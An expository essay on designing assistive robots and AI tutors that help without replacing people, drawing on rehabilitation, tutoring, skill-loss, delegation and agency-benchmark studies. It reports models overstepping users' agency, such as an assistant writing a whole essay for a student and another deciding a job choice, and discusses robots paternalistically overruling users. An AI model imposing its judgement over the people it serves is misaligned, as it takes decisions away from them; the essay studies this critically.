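Suppose that the robot can either open the jar or just loosen the lid and let the person finish. Loosening is slower and loses 1 point a day compared with opening. After 10 days of practice the person can open the jar alone, which is worth 3 points a day more to them than having the robot do it. Over T days, where T is at least 10, partial help beats full help by

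3 × (T − 10) − 10

points. The difference is −1 after 13 days and +2 after 14. A robot trained on a 13-day total therefore opens the jar, and one trained on a 14-day total loosens the lid, although the person and the jar are the same in both cases.

Practice may also fail. If the person has only a 50% chance of recovering, and the robot goes back to opening the jar when they don't, the total has to cover at least 17 days.

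A discount factor also limits the horizon, but less visibly. With a factor γ per day and no end date, the practice increases the total discounted reward only if 3γ¹⁰ is greater than 1 − γ¹⁰, which requires γ above about 0.87. However, designers usually set the factor per step, and steps are short. At 0.95 per minute, a point an hour from now counts for less than 5% of a point now, and a point tomorrow counts for practically nothing.

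A long horizon doesn't help if the simulated person used in training never improves. Loosening the lid then loses a point every day, so the robot learns to open the jar however large T is. The designer needs a simulated person who gets stronger with practice, and the state has to include that strength.

### Help that fades in rehabilitation

Therapists who retrain an arm or leg after a stroke try to give the least help with which the patient can complete the movement. Robots that follow this principle use assist-as-needed control. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, expressed it as a cost for the robot to minimise at each step of a walk:

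J = ½ (movement error)² + ½ λ (robot force)²

The first term favours correcting the person and the second favours leaving them alone. Minimising J, together with a model of how people adapt, gives a rule of roughly this form:

next force = f × present force + correction for the last error

where f is a forgetting factor below 1. With f = 0.4 and no errors, a force of 10 newtons falls to 4 at the next step and 1.6 at the one after.

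People adapt to a disturbance in much the same way. They carry over part of their muscle force from one step to the next, by an average factor of 0.76 in the researchers' earlier measurements, and correct for errors. The robot's factor has to be lower than the person's. Otherwise the robot keeps applying force while the person's effort declines, and it ends up doing the work. With the researchers' settings, the robot's factor was about 0.4.

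They tested this on ten people without injuries walking on a treadmill. To imitate an impairment, a robot pushed one leg upwards at each step with about 6% of the person's body weight. The same robot also supplied the help. To find out what people had learned, the researchers sometimes switched off both the push and the help without warning. Someone who has learned to press down against the push will then step too low.

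Four of the ten also walked with the robot's factor set to 0.90. For these four, the robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and they showed significantly less sign of having learned to resist it. With the lower factor, the robot's help shrank but never reached zero, because the robot kept reacting to normal variation in people's steps. When the researchers then set it to ignore errors within each person's normal range, the help faded to zero. People seemed to learn about as much as they had without any help, and their errors at the start were much smaller.

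Emken and colleagues point out that this kind of help can slow learning. When mistakes are harmless, a robot may teach faster by exaggerating a person's errors.

It is surprising that this works, because J covers only the next step and contains nothing about learning. The penalty on the robot's force can substitute for a long horizon because the person has to supply whatever force the robot withholds, and gets practice by doing so. This substitute fails for someone with permanent nerve damage, who would make the effort and the errors without recovering.

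Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, worked with stroke patients, using an air-powered frame that supports the arm. The robot learns how much force the patient lacks at each of 120 points in space. For one point and one direction, a simplified version of the rule is

change in force = g × tracking error − force / τ

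where g sets how strongly the robot reacts to errors and τ how slowly its help fades. Without the fading term, nothing lowers the force once the hand is on target. With it, the force settles where the two terms cancel, so the hand always trails the target a little.

Eleven people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier moved a hand from side to side to follow a cursor. Without the fading term, the robot ended up carrying nearly the whole weight of each participant's arm, even when people with mild impairments could have lifted much of it themselves. With the term, people with milder impairments got less support, and the average error stayed below 2 cm.

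The researchers call the patients' behaviour slacking. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, a retrospective on this line of work, defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the movement error is small. Because the reduction is automatic, it is weak evidence of what the patient wants. A robot that infers wishes from behaviour could easily mistake it for a request and help more, which could reduce the patient's effort further.

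It is less certain whether fading improves recovery. Wolbrecht and colleagues measured forces and errors during the sessions but didn't test for therapeutic benefit. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less, and reports that purely passive movement brings no appreciable improvement. But patients who slack more may differ in other ways, such as being more tired or more severely ill.

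The retrospective mentions only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, an early walking robot had no measures against slacking, and in the other, the robot moved the wrists of passive patients. Wolbrecht and colleagues suggest a cleaner test in which two groups would practise the same movements with robots set to different forgetting rates, so that only the patients' effort differed.

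### Tutors trained on what the student can solve

A tutor has to decide how much to explain, because too much leaves the student with nothing to work out and too little leaves them stuck. Koedinger and Aleven, who study computer tutors, called this the assistance dilemma in a 2007 article. A language model trained to give good answers tends to give the student the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model as a maths tutor with a different reward. The tutor talks with a simulated student, which is another language model. When the conversation ends, the student tries the problem several times and judge models assess the teaching. The tutor then receives

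r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where r_sol is the share of the student's final answers that are correct. The value of r_ped is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation and 0 if any judge rejects it, for example because the tutor gave away the solution. A rejected conversation therefore loses λ points.

Suppose the penalty λ is 0.75. If the tutor states the answer, the student gets it right every time, but the judges reject the conversation, so the tutor earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the tutor only gives hints and the student then succeeds in 40% of attempts, the tutor earns 0.4. With λ = 0, stating the answer would earn 1 and giving hints would still earn 0.4.

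The researchers trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 500 others. The table shows how many percentage points the student's success rate rose between the start and end of the conversation, and how often the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Solution given away |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
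| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (Google's tutoring model) | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Even a moderate penalty removed most of the leaks and kept most of the rise in success. The tutors in the last two rows hardly ever gave away an answer, but their students also improved little. The figures don't change smoothly with λ, so small differences between neighbouring rows probably mean nothing.

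The formula rewards what the student can do immediately after the conversation. The simulated student answers the same problem while it can still see the whole conversation, and its abilities never change. A tutor that writes down the solution therefore earns the full r_sol, and only the penalty discourages it from doing so.

If the tutor were rewarded for how well a student solves a new problem a week later, leaking an answer would bring it almost no reward, so no separate penalty for leaking would be needed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues agree that a delayed test would be the true measure of learning, but they leave it to later work because the signal arrives so late. They also haven't tried the tutor with real students.

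*PEARL* (2026) extends the judges' part of the reward. Its judge scores a whole conversation on accuracy, avoidance of answer leaks, demand on the student's attention, emotional support and several other criteria. The judge also receives a record of how well the student understood the problem as the conversation went on, so it can assess whether a hint suited that student. A separate penalty for the number of turns favours telling over asking, much as a penalty per minute favours a robot that makes all the coffee. The criterion on leaks therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh this penalty.

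### What happens when the assistant is taken away

Experiments with real people can measure what simulated students can't. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study had nearly 1,000 students in three groups. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant. Another used GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had no AI.

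During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without it. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. A designer who used practice scores as the reward would have judged both assistants successful.

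GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its errors, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some of the harm to their learning may therefore have come from its wrong answers.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in two of their three experiments by giving the assistant the correct solutions in advance. They recruited 1,222 people online and randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-5. After 10 to 15 minutes at most, they removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

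| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could solve 3 by copying from the assistant. When the researchers replaced this rule with a pretest taken without AI, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

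In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the control group, which had no AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that hints are harmless. Those who had access to AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, even though they had worked without AI just as the control group had. This suggests that part of the difference between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints comes from differences between the people themselves, even though their pretest scores were similar.

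Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, so skipping didn't reduce their pay. Since the test came immediately, the loss might have passed within an hour.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, a fairly large difference (reported as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%). That group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

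How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal here too:

- Four people had it write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz.
- Seven people asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%.
- Two people had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%.

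These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. Still, the two people in the last group seem to have learned the most, even though the assistant wrote their code. This is some evidence against trying to protect learning by adding a reward for each step the person does.

All three experiments found lower average performance after unrestricted help, and the clear gains came while people still had the help. Shen and Tamkin also describe studies of writing and data tasks in which AI improved people's work only while they used it. Losing a temporary advantage is much less worrying than performing worse than people who never had help.

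Nobody yet knows how years of such help affect people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) stresses that no one has shown AI to erode skills across a population, and that the results of controlled studies vary considerably with how the AI helps. It proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take alone, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation. A designer who wanted to reward later ability would need data of this kind, because the reward for a hint would depend on a test taken weeks later.

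### When a person wants no lesson

Someone who asks a robot to open a jar may want coffee and no hand exercises. A robot that only loosens the lid because its reward covers 14 days overrules that person for their own good. A tutor that withholds answers does the same to an adult who needs one fraction worked out for a recipe. The robot may be right that practice would help, but that doesn't settle who should decide. It may also be wrong, since a person whose illness is getting worse would go through the slow mornings and never reach the 3 points a day.

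*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers debated whether designers should constrain AI to protect people's agency and, if so, whose values should prevail. Some worried that rigid constraints would make education more uniform. The participants also discussed starting with a narrow role for the AI and widening it as learners gain skill. A rehabilitation robot does the reverse, helping less as the patient improves. Widening the AI's role makes sense if the aim is for people to know the work well enough to judge what the AI does for them.

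One answer to the objection is to let the person set the horizon T, since the mathematics doesn't require the designer to choose it. If they say "just today", the robot opens the jar. If they choose a month, it loosens the lid, and they end up 3 × 20 − 10 = 50 points ahead. They can choose a month for the jar and a day for everything else. They don't need to understand reward functions, because the robot could offer a choice between coffee a little sooner every day and about ten slower mornings, after which they probably wouldn't need help with the jar.

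If the robot asks every morning, a person who is always in a hurry will say "just today" each time. Each answer is reasonable for that day, but after a month they have had no practice and have missed the 50 points. If the robot instead asks once about the whole month and lets them opt out on busy days, they still come out 41 points ahead with three days off during the practice, assuming that these only delay recovery.

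The help itself may also influence the choice. Liu and colleagues suspect that once an AI finishes a task in seconds, doing it alone starts to feel slow, so each use makes the next more attractive. A person who sets the horizon after a month of full help may therefore choose differently than they would have at the start, which again raises the question of whether approval now or endorsement later should count. Liu and colleagues expect user-side remedies, such as an AI that asks questions instead of answering, to help only marginally, because people will still be tempted to hand over the work. If so, a setting that people can change at any moment does little to protect them. Delaying changes to the setting would protect them better but bring back some of the paternalism.

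The objection is weaker when other people depend on the skill. Shen and Tamkin worry about programmers who will have to find errors in AI-written code for safety-critical systems. An employer who insists that they practise is partly protecting everyone who relies on the code, and a programmer who would rather skip the lesson can't waive those people's interest for them. Usually nobody else depends on whether someone can open a jar at home, so a person who never wants to open one again can permanently set the horizon to a day.

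## What people want to hand over and what they want to do themselves

A new robot can't tell whether its user would rather never open a jar again or practise every morning, so its designer has to give it a starting estimate, such as a 0.3 probability that someone values filling the coffee machine themselves. Trials of assistive robots, surveys and records of conversations with language models give some idea of what that estimate should be.

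### Robot arms and feeding robots

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways of controlling a robot arm designed for wheelchairs. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used the arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. In manual mode, the person moved and turned the gripper with separate commands. In autonomous mode, they clicked on an object on a screen and the robot fetched it.

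The two modes took about equally long, and autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but people's satisfaction did not rise to match the effort saved. A designer who treats the person's effort as something to minimize, as the Minecraft researchers did when they counted human actions, would have expected people to be happier with autonomous mode.

An earlier paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, apparently covers the same trial and helps explain what satisfaction means here. They used a questionnaire about how the device affected people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem. Manual users had more opportunity to feel competent. Over the three weeks, their average times and numbers of commands fell markedly, while autonomous users mainly became more consistent. Manual users may have found getting better satisfying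 in itself, although the trial didn't test this.

The trial also doesn't show that anyone preferred manual control. Each person used only one mode, assigned at random, so nobody could compare the two. With only ten people, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

The objects stood on two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Fetching objects from the low shelf was significantly harder in manual mode, but shelf height made no significant difference in autonomous mode. This suggests a form of bottleneck help in which the person fetches objects from the higher shelf and the robot takes over for the lower one, but the trial didn't include such a mode.

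Karim (2023) cites several studies of feeding robots in which people did not always like full autonomy best. Yet a robot that does nearly all the physical work can make people feel more independent. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments ate yogurt from a spoon held by a robot. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, failing only when a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their independence at 4.5 with the robot and 3.25 with their usual feeding arrangements, and their comfort at 4.75 with the robot and 2.88 without it.

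Only eight people took part, and they were comparing a short trial with something they live with every day. Still, the result suggests a problem with a reward that adds a bonus for each step the person does. For someone who can't lift a spoon, the bonus would be zero under either arrangement, so the reward would not count the gain in independence that these people reported.

How people judge a robot may also depend on what they can do without it. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports ratings which suggest that people with milder mobility limitations expected more of a feeding robot than people with more severe limitations did. A plausible reason is that someone who can almost manage a fork compares the robot with feeding themselves. If so, a designer can't assume that one group's satisfaction scores apply to another, even when the robot behaves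 identically with both.

### What people say they would delegate

Surveys cover far more people and tasks than trials with robots do, but they rely on people imagining the help. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

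People chose "none" in 16.0% of answers and "the entire amount" in 15.0%, so most answers fell in between. The averages for the nine areas ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel.

| Area | Average | Wanted none | Wanted the entire amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The average answer for personal finance is close to 2 ("a moderate amount"), but more than a third of the answers were at one extreme or the other. An agent that did a moderate amount for everyone would suit none of the people who gave those extreme answers.

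The researchers also asked how worried people were that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. People who worried more wanted less automation, and this link is statistically clear but small. Each step on the five-point worry scale went with 0.077 points less automation, so extremely worried people wanted about 0.3 points less than people who weren't worried at all. The link with trust was much stronger, at 0.473 points per step, or about 1.9 points across its whole scale.

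The small figure may understate how much fulfilment matters, because the researchers calculated it while holding several other answers constant, including how far people wanted the AI to take the lead. Someone who would miss an activity probably also wants the AI to lead less, and the calculation counts that part of their reluctance under the answer about leading rather than fulfilment. The researchers also asked people who had done a task before how they felt about doing it. That rating is closer to a participation preference, but they left it out of the calculation.

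The answers are hard to turn into a reward because they depended heavily on whether people trusted the AI, even though the question asked them to suppose that it could do the whole task. As in the interviews with older adults about household robots, someone may say "none" because they enjoy the task or because they fear mistakes. If a designer converted these refusals directly into a bonus for people doing the work themselves, the agent would keep leaving the work to people who had refused only because they feared mistakes, even after it became reliable.

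Everyone in the sample had already used AI, and 61.9% viewed it positively, so the results don't represent people who avoid AI. Wheeler and colleagues also note that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

### Keeping the final say

People who accepted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person stays involved or keeps the final authority.

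The survey gives stronger evidence that people want AI to do or share their work than that they want the final say. Of the 2,156 respondents who gave usable answers, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, 66.2% asked it to help or work alongside them, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override what the AI did. The true share who want the final say is probably higher, because respondents weren't asked about it directly and many may have taken it for granted. But the survey doesn't establish that it is a majority.

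These descriptions differed greatly by task. In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, people wanted the AI to do the job, while in 91.9% of answers about support with emotional distress, they wanted it to help or work alongside them. One researcher sorted all the answers, discussing doubtful ones with colleagues, so someone else might have sorted some differently.

Having the final say is useful only if people can use it well. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, a much older language model. The agent first wrote a plan for a task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers varied two things independently:

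- whether people could edit the plan or had to accept it as written;
- whether people checked each action, and could correct or replace it, or the agent ran through all of them alone.

Three of the six tasks began with a flawed plan. Taking part helped people repair such plans and fix errors during execution, though they sometimes made the plan worse. It didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result, perhaps because a wrong plan often looked plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions.

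An approval step therefore takes effort, and a reward should count that effort. The experiment can't show who would have accepted it, because the researchers decided how much each person took part. Someone who wants to approve payments from their own account may accept the effort even if they rarely catch a mistake.

### Five levels of human agency

Wheeler and colleagues describe a larger 2025 survey of paid work, led by Yijia Shao at Stanford University, that covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. A reward based only on technical necessity would therefore leave these workers with less to do than they want.

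The survey used a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

- H1: the AI acts alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners.
- H4: the person leads and the AI assists.
- H5: the person is in complete control.

In the coffee task, a robot that makes coffee unasked would be at H1, and a robot that only opens the jar would probably be at H4. The scale describes how much a person is involved, but not in which parts of the task. A person who chooses the beans and one who fills the machine might both be at H3, though neither would want to swap. The scale also combines doing the work with deciding about it, although someone who orders a coffee at the press of a button makes the decision and does little of the work.

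Wheeler and colleagues separate four things that a single level combines: how much of the task the AI carries out, how much the person stays involved, how far the AI directs the work, and who has authority over important actions. In their data, how much collaboration people thought a task needed was not independently associated with how much automation they wanted. A person can want the AI to do most of a task and still want to stay involved.

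### What people do in 250,000 conversations

Records of actual use avoid the problem of imagined scenarios. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate about 245,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude on the agency scale. The conversations came from two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of them, and the AI worked alone or with minimal input (H1 or H2) in 18.2%.

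The share at H1 or H2 varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Conversations at H1 or H2 |
|---|---|
| Making presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Within nearly every kind of task, however, conversations ranged over the whole scale. Some people closely directed the design of their slides, and others asked for a finished set. Fixing the agent's share of the work for each type of task would therefore fail to suit many users. The researchers received only grouped data, so they couldn't tell whether different people work differently or the same people vary from day to day. Differences between people would call for a separate estimate for each user, while day-to-day variation would call for an estimate that the agent can revise quickly.

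The high share of human-led conversations is weaker evidence of what people want. A chatbot can't replace a faulty cable or take someone's medicine, so in those tasks the person has to act whether they enjoy it or not. The data also leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products in which the AI carries out longer tasks by itself. And a record of conversations contains only work that people brought to the AI, so someone who loves writing letters and never asks for help with them doesn't appear in it.

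The same users can look like leaders on one scale and delegators on another. When the researchers rated how far people broke their requests into steps, 41% of conversations got the lowest rating, meaning that the user asked for the whole output at once. The researchers interpret this as a sign that most people think of the AI as something to delegate to. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least serious tasks and 13% of those about the most serious, so they seem to keep more of the work for themselves when mistakes matter.

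The automated labels add more uncertainty. For each measure, the researchers labelled ten conversations from a public collection by hand and compared their labels with a language model's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. Because the instructions were adjusted to fit these conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence of accuracy on the other quarter of a million. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking labels against the Claude conversations themselves.

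### How language models score on respecting agency

Benchmarks instead measure whether AI systems leave people room to act. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) collected 809 behaviours from 26 sources and tested for them in ten language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of the behaviours are desirable, such as inviting the user to reflect on their own reasoning, and others are undesirable, such as making a value judgement for them. For each behaviour, a language model played a teenage or adult user in conversations of up to six turns, and another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

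One source is HumanAgencyBench, an earlier benchmark that tests, among other things, whether assistants encourage learning and leave important decisions to users. The HumanAgencyBench figures below come from ImpactBench's adaptation of it.

| Behaviours tested | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
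| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Adapted from HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |

Models did worse on agency than on most other topics, and worst on learning. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the whole essay and introduced it as "ready to paste in".

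These percentages don't measure how often models overstep in ordinary use, because the model playing the user was instructed to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the assistant resisted. Real users sometimes push too, but many never do.

One result casts some doubt on the scoring. Seven of the undesirable behaviours involve imposing the AI's judgement on a user's plans, and every model was scored as showing all seven in every conversation. That is 420 failures out of 420 across three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. Perhaps all ten models really are that intrusive, but the definitions may also be so broad that they count ordinary advice.

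Outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority view matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed less with each other. On four behaviours that several of them had rated for the same conversations, any two gave the same verdict 44.4% to 73.3% of the time. If specialists disagree this often about whether a reply respected someone's agency, a designer shouldn't expect a precise reward from an automated judge.

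A benchmark of this kind also applies one standard to every user. In another conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped them weigh the options, but when they grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told them to "Turn down this offer". Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as the AI deciding for the user. A real person might have asked because they had thought about it for weeks and wanted a second opinion. A model trained to maximise the benchmark score would learn to withhold its verdict from that person too. Developers can use the score to spot a model that tends to take over, but it doesn't measure what a particular user wanted.

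### From averages to one person's reward

A designer could use all these figures to set an agent's starting estimate, but they narrow it less than one might hope. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the most common answer, that the AI should do "a lot" of the task, made up only 25.8% of answers. An agent that assumed this for everyone would be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

Knowing the area of life hardly helps predict a person's answer. The variance of the nine area averages is about 0.07, compared with about 1.67 for all the answers, so the area accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The rest comes from differences between people, between tasks in the same area, and chance. These are hard to separate in this survey because each person judged only one task per area. In any case, the agent has to learn most of what it needs from the person it is helping.

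The coffee robot also has to learn more than one number. So far, it has had a single bonus of w points for each step the person does. Some people may care less about doing the steps than about having the final say. Suppose having the final say is worth v points to them. The robot can let them have it by asking once before it fills the machine, which takes 6 seconds and loses 0.1 points. With bottleneck help, the person has the final say anyway, because nothing happens until they fill the machine.

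| Helper | Return | Wants the final say (w = 0, v = 1) | Wants to do the work (w = 2, v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover without asking | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Takeover after asking | 6.9 + v | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Bottleneck help | 5 + 2w + v | 6 | 9 |

Both people might wave the robot away when it reaches for the machine unasked. A robot that models only w would conclude that both want to do the work and switch to bottleneck help. This is right for the second person, but it lowers the first person's return from 7 to 6. A robot that also models v would have a reason to ask "Shall I fill it?", and the answer would tell the two people apart.

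People can also adjust the help directly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), users tried out a robot arm and customised how it shared control with them. They made the trade-offs themselves, so the designers didn't have to write down what each user valued. All 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, settled on a form of assistance.

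The form of assistance a person settles on may not be the best one for them, because people can choose well only among settings they have tried. Someone who has never had to confirm an action may not know whether they would find it reassuring or tiresome. A single setting also wouldn't suit the person who wanted a robot to water the plants only on busy weekdays.

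## Where assisting ends and replacing begins

People who ask to be helped but not replaced can mean different things. One may want to do most of the work, another to make the decisions, and a third to stay able to manage alone. This is partly why the line between assisting and replacing, which Du and colleagues called unclear, is hard to draw.

### Six tests on six cases

Each test below gives a condition under which an agent replaces a person. If the condition doesn't hold, the agent assists.

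- **Work:** the agent does more than half of the work.
- **Decisions:** the agent makes more than half of the choices the person cares about.
- **Capability:** the agent does a step that the person would probably have managed alone.
- **Influence:** once the agent has started, nothing the person can do changes the result.
- **Skill:** after some time with the help, the person can do less alone than they could have done without it.
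- **Endorsement:** the person, knowing how the help turned out and what else was possible, would rather have done more themselves.

The influence test is an all-or-nothing version of empowerment.

The answers depend on details, so the six cases need some:

- **Coffee jar:** a robot opens the jar, and a person with a permanently weak grip fills the machine and presses start.
- **Powered wheelchair:** a person who can't walk or push a manual chair steers with a joystick.
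- **Feeding robot:** a person who can't lift a spoon chooses each bite with a button, and the robot brings it.
- **Boilerplate code:** an assistant writes 60 routine lines of a 100-line program. An experienced programmer checks them and writes the rest.
- **Condolence letter:** someone who writes well asks a language model for a letter to a grieving friend. They send it unchanged and are content with it.
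- **Homework:** a student can't solve a problem yet but could with a few hints. An agent solves it and submits the answer. The student later fails a similar exam question and wishes they had practised.

| Case | Work | Decisions | Capability | Influence | Skill | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee jar | assists | assists | assists | assists | assists | assists |
| Powered wheelchair | replaces | assists | assists | assists | assists | assists |
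| Feeding robot | replaces | assists | assists | assists | assists | assists |
| Boilerplate code | replaces | assists | replaces | assists | assists | assists |
| Condolence letter | replaces | replaces | replaces | assists | assists | assists |
| Homework | replaces | replaces | assists | replaces | replaces | replaces |

The tests give the same result only for the coffee jar, and that agreement depends on how work is measured. The robot works for 1 of the 5 minutes, but opening the jar may well take more muscular effort than the other two steps together. No single unit fits all six cases, so the table counts physical effort for the wheelchair and the feeding robot, and text for the last three.

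The wheelchair counts as replacing its user only under the work test. Hardly anyone would describe it that way, which is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

The capability test has the opposite problem. It closely matches the definition of takeover, but it counts the homework as assistance because the student couldn't have solved the problem that evening. Many people would call the homework the clearest replacement of the six.

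The last three columns are identical in this example, but small changes to it would make them differ. If the agent only displays the answer and the student submits it, the student can still change the result but learns no more than before. If the student needs only the course credit and never wants to do maths again, they may endorse the help even though they lost the practice.

A feeding robot can also move from assisting to replacing without doing any more physical work. If it starts choosing bites for someone who can choose their own, it replaces that person by both the decision test and the capability test.

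### How finely to divide the task

The robot does all the work of opening the jar, a third of the steps in making coffee, and perhaps a tenth of the steps in getting breakfast. By the work test, it replaces the person in opening the jar but assists them in making coffee. A robot that makes all the coffee likewise replaces the person in that task but assists them in getting breakfast. A designer who wants to call a robot assistive can nearly always find a larger activity of which it does only a small part.

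The choice of units isn't completely arbitrary, because some steps belong together. *Human-AI Collaboration* describes a trade-off in handing part of a task to AI. That part gets done more efficiently, but it may no longer fit the whole. For example, a language model writing the middle paragraph of a condolence letter could use a memory that the writer had saved for the end. The paper proposes that the person check the part against the aim of the whole task. This check is a new step that didn't exist when one person wrote the whole letter.

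Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give an everyday example of a step that is hard to separate from the rest of a job. Filing expense claims takes little training, but professionals who travel for work usually file their own because only they know why they spent the money. A good division of labour would leave such steps with the person who has the information.

How easily a task can be handed over is a poor guide to how much people care about doing it themselves. Filling the coffee machine needs no private knowledge and is easy to hand over, but it may be the part of the morning the person likes best.

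### The same help for a different person or period

The skill test compares a person who had help with the same person without it, so its result depends on the baseline and the length of the comparison. Sending one generated condolence letter won't make anybody a worse writer, but sending only generated letters for ten years might.

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, distinguishes three ways a tool can take over mental work. Displacement is harmful and reduces people's skills, enhancement is beneficial and builds new ones, and replacement is neutral because it leaves skills unchanged. Guest's use of "replacement" is milder than the ordinary sense of the word.

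Guest's best example is a calculator. For a child who hasn't learned to add, it is mostly displacement, because the child can get the answers without learning to add. An adult who can already add loses no skill and saves time. Guest's discussion suggests the adult's calculator is probably enhancement, but a table in the same paper lists it as replacement. Enhancement and replacement are hard to tell apart when a tool makes someone faster without teaching them anything.

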